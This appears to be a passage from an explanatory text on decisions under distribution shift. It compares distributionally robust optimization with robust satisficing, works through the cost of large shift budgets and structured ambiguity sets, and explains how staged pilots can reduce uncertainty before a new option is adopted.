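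The radius in this bound does not have to include an allowance for sampling error, because sampling error has its own term. An analyst who wants to bound the option's actual value at the target, as in the running example, must also subtract r_n.

A robust method does not always improve on the ordinary decision. In Li and colleagues' earlier example, with loss |1 − xz| and z equal to 1 at the source, the falling and rising terms cancel exactly until the ball reaches the target. For any radius below 1, the robust method chooses x = 1, as the ordinary method does.

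Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing, which requires an acceptable loss instead of a radius. The analyst accepts an average loss in the log that is ε above the lowest possible one. The method then finds the decision with the smallest k for which, under every distribution,

expected loss ≤ acceptable loss + k × distance from the logged distribution.

In the bound for this method, the shift term is k times the full distance between source and target, and ε is the extra loss accepted for robustness. A larger ε allows a smaller k. In the example, setting ε = 0.5 gives x = 0.5. If z stays at 1, this decision has a loss of 0.5, while the ordinary decision has no loss. If z moves to 3, the loss is still 0.5, but the ordinary decision's loss rises to 2.

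Which method has the better bound depends on what the analyst knows about the shift. If the analyst knows its size but not its direction, DRO has the better bound, apart from sampling error. Setting the radius to the known size makes DRO's shift term zero, while satisficing still has a shift term and gives up about as much performance for robustness.

Satisficing can do better than DRO if the analyst knows the direction of the shift but greatly underestimates its size. Its shift term is smaller than DRO's if the guessed distance is at most 1 − k/L of the true one, or 40% when k/L is 0.6. Its cost is also lower, because it uses the known direction, while DRO assumes the worst one. If the guess is correct or too large, the bounds do not show which method is better. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated stocking several locations before a rise in demand. Satisficing had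 lower total costs when early orders were cheap and the planner had greatly underestimated the rise.

### When the rule never adopts anything new

A shift budget large enough to be safe may make the rule keep the known option almost every time. With s at 3.1 points, the margin is 5.1 points even with unlimited logged data, so a new option would need an observed rate above 65.1% to replace one that succeeds 60% of the time. In the Michigan voting experiment, a KL budget of 0.4 had this effect, producing a policy that sent almost nobody a letter.

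As in the earlier example of a single new site, this caution gives up an average gain of two points by rejecting the new option everywhere. The new option would gain 2.5 points from the targets where it is better and lose 0.5 points from the others, both averaged over all targets. Giving up the gain to avoid the loss may be right if failures are catastrophic, but it is hard to justify for a shop choosing between two offers.

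Keeping the known option can also be risky because its rate may fall, although the running example assumes that it is 60% everywhere. If both options respond to the same local conditions, the analyst should apply the shift budget to the difference between them. Suppose the known option's source rate is exactly 60% and both options' rates shift with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. If the shifts have a correlation of 0.95, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.0 point. With 8,000 trials, the lower bound on the new option's lead is then just above zero, so the rule selects the new option. With a correlation of 0.9, the bound is about −0.5 points, so the rule keeps the known option.

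Structured ambiguity sets use this kind of knowledge to rule out implausible changes. Without structure, even a small budget can dominate the decision. Chan and colleagues show that if a share ρ of the probability may move anywhere, the worst expected cost is at least (1 − ρ) times the observed average plus ρ times the highest possible cost. For repairs that cost $100 on average and at most $10,000, a 3% budget makes the worst expected cost at least 0.97 × $100 + 0.03 × $10,000 = $397. If costs have no upper limit, the worst expected cost is infinite for any budget above zero.

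Chan and colleagues argue that this excessive caution comes from making no assumptions about the true distribution, not from robust optimization itself. If the analyst knows the distribution's shape but not its center, the set can exclude distributions with an arbitrary cluster of extreme costs. They prove that, for a common class of such shapes, the restricted set is never wider than the interval from an outlier-resistant estimator that Peter Huber proposed in 1964.

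In reinforcement learning, Blanchet and colleagues allow a separate budget for each component of the state. A clinic could allow large changes in how often patients return for appointments but only small ones in how their blood pressure responds to a drug. As with Liu and colleagues' feature weights, the analyst needs evidence or scientific reasons for the restriction.

Treating the shift as random instead of adversarial can also reduce the margin, but in the running example the reduction is less than a point. It helps more when many separate shifts affect the result. Suppose a policy has ten steps, and the expected reward at each shifts with a standard deviation of 0.05. Allowing for an unfavorable shift of 1.645 standard deviations at every step requires a margin of 0.82. If the shifts are independent, they partly cancel, and a 95% margin for the total is only 0.26. This reduction disappears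 if one cause, such as a new clinical protocol, lowers the reward at every step.

Staged deployment reduces the uncertainty itself by trying the new option on a limited number of target cases and combining the results with the log. With s at 3.1 points, the log of 8,000 trials counts as about 252 trials from the target. If the pilot also has a success rate of 62%, the combined margin falls below two points after about 1,440 pilot cases, compared with about 1,700 without the log. If the pilot's rate is 65%, about 280 cases are enough. If the true rate at the target is 59%, a pilot of 1,440 cases produces about 14 fewer successes than the known option would have, while full adoption would produce ten fewer per thousand cases for as long as it lasted.

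Pilots at several sites also let the analyst update the shift budget. If the results imply that s is one point instead of 3.1, the lower bound for another site of the same kind rises to 60.1%, and under the rule the analyst can adopt the new option there without a pilot.

The analyst should decide in advance when to examine the pilot's results, because checking after every case and stopping at the first favorable bound makes a mistaken adoption more likely. With five planned checks, a 1% chance of failure at each keeps the overall chance of failure at or below 5%. The pilot cases must also resemble later ones, which they may not if the most experienced staff run the pilot. If outcomes take years to appear, or a single failure would be intolerable, the analyst may have to decide without a pilot, using a budget based on other evidence.
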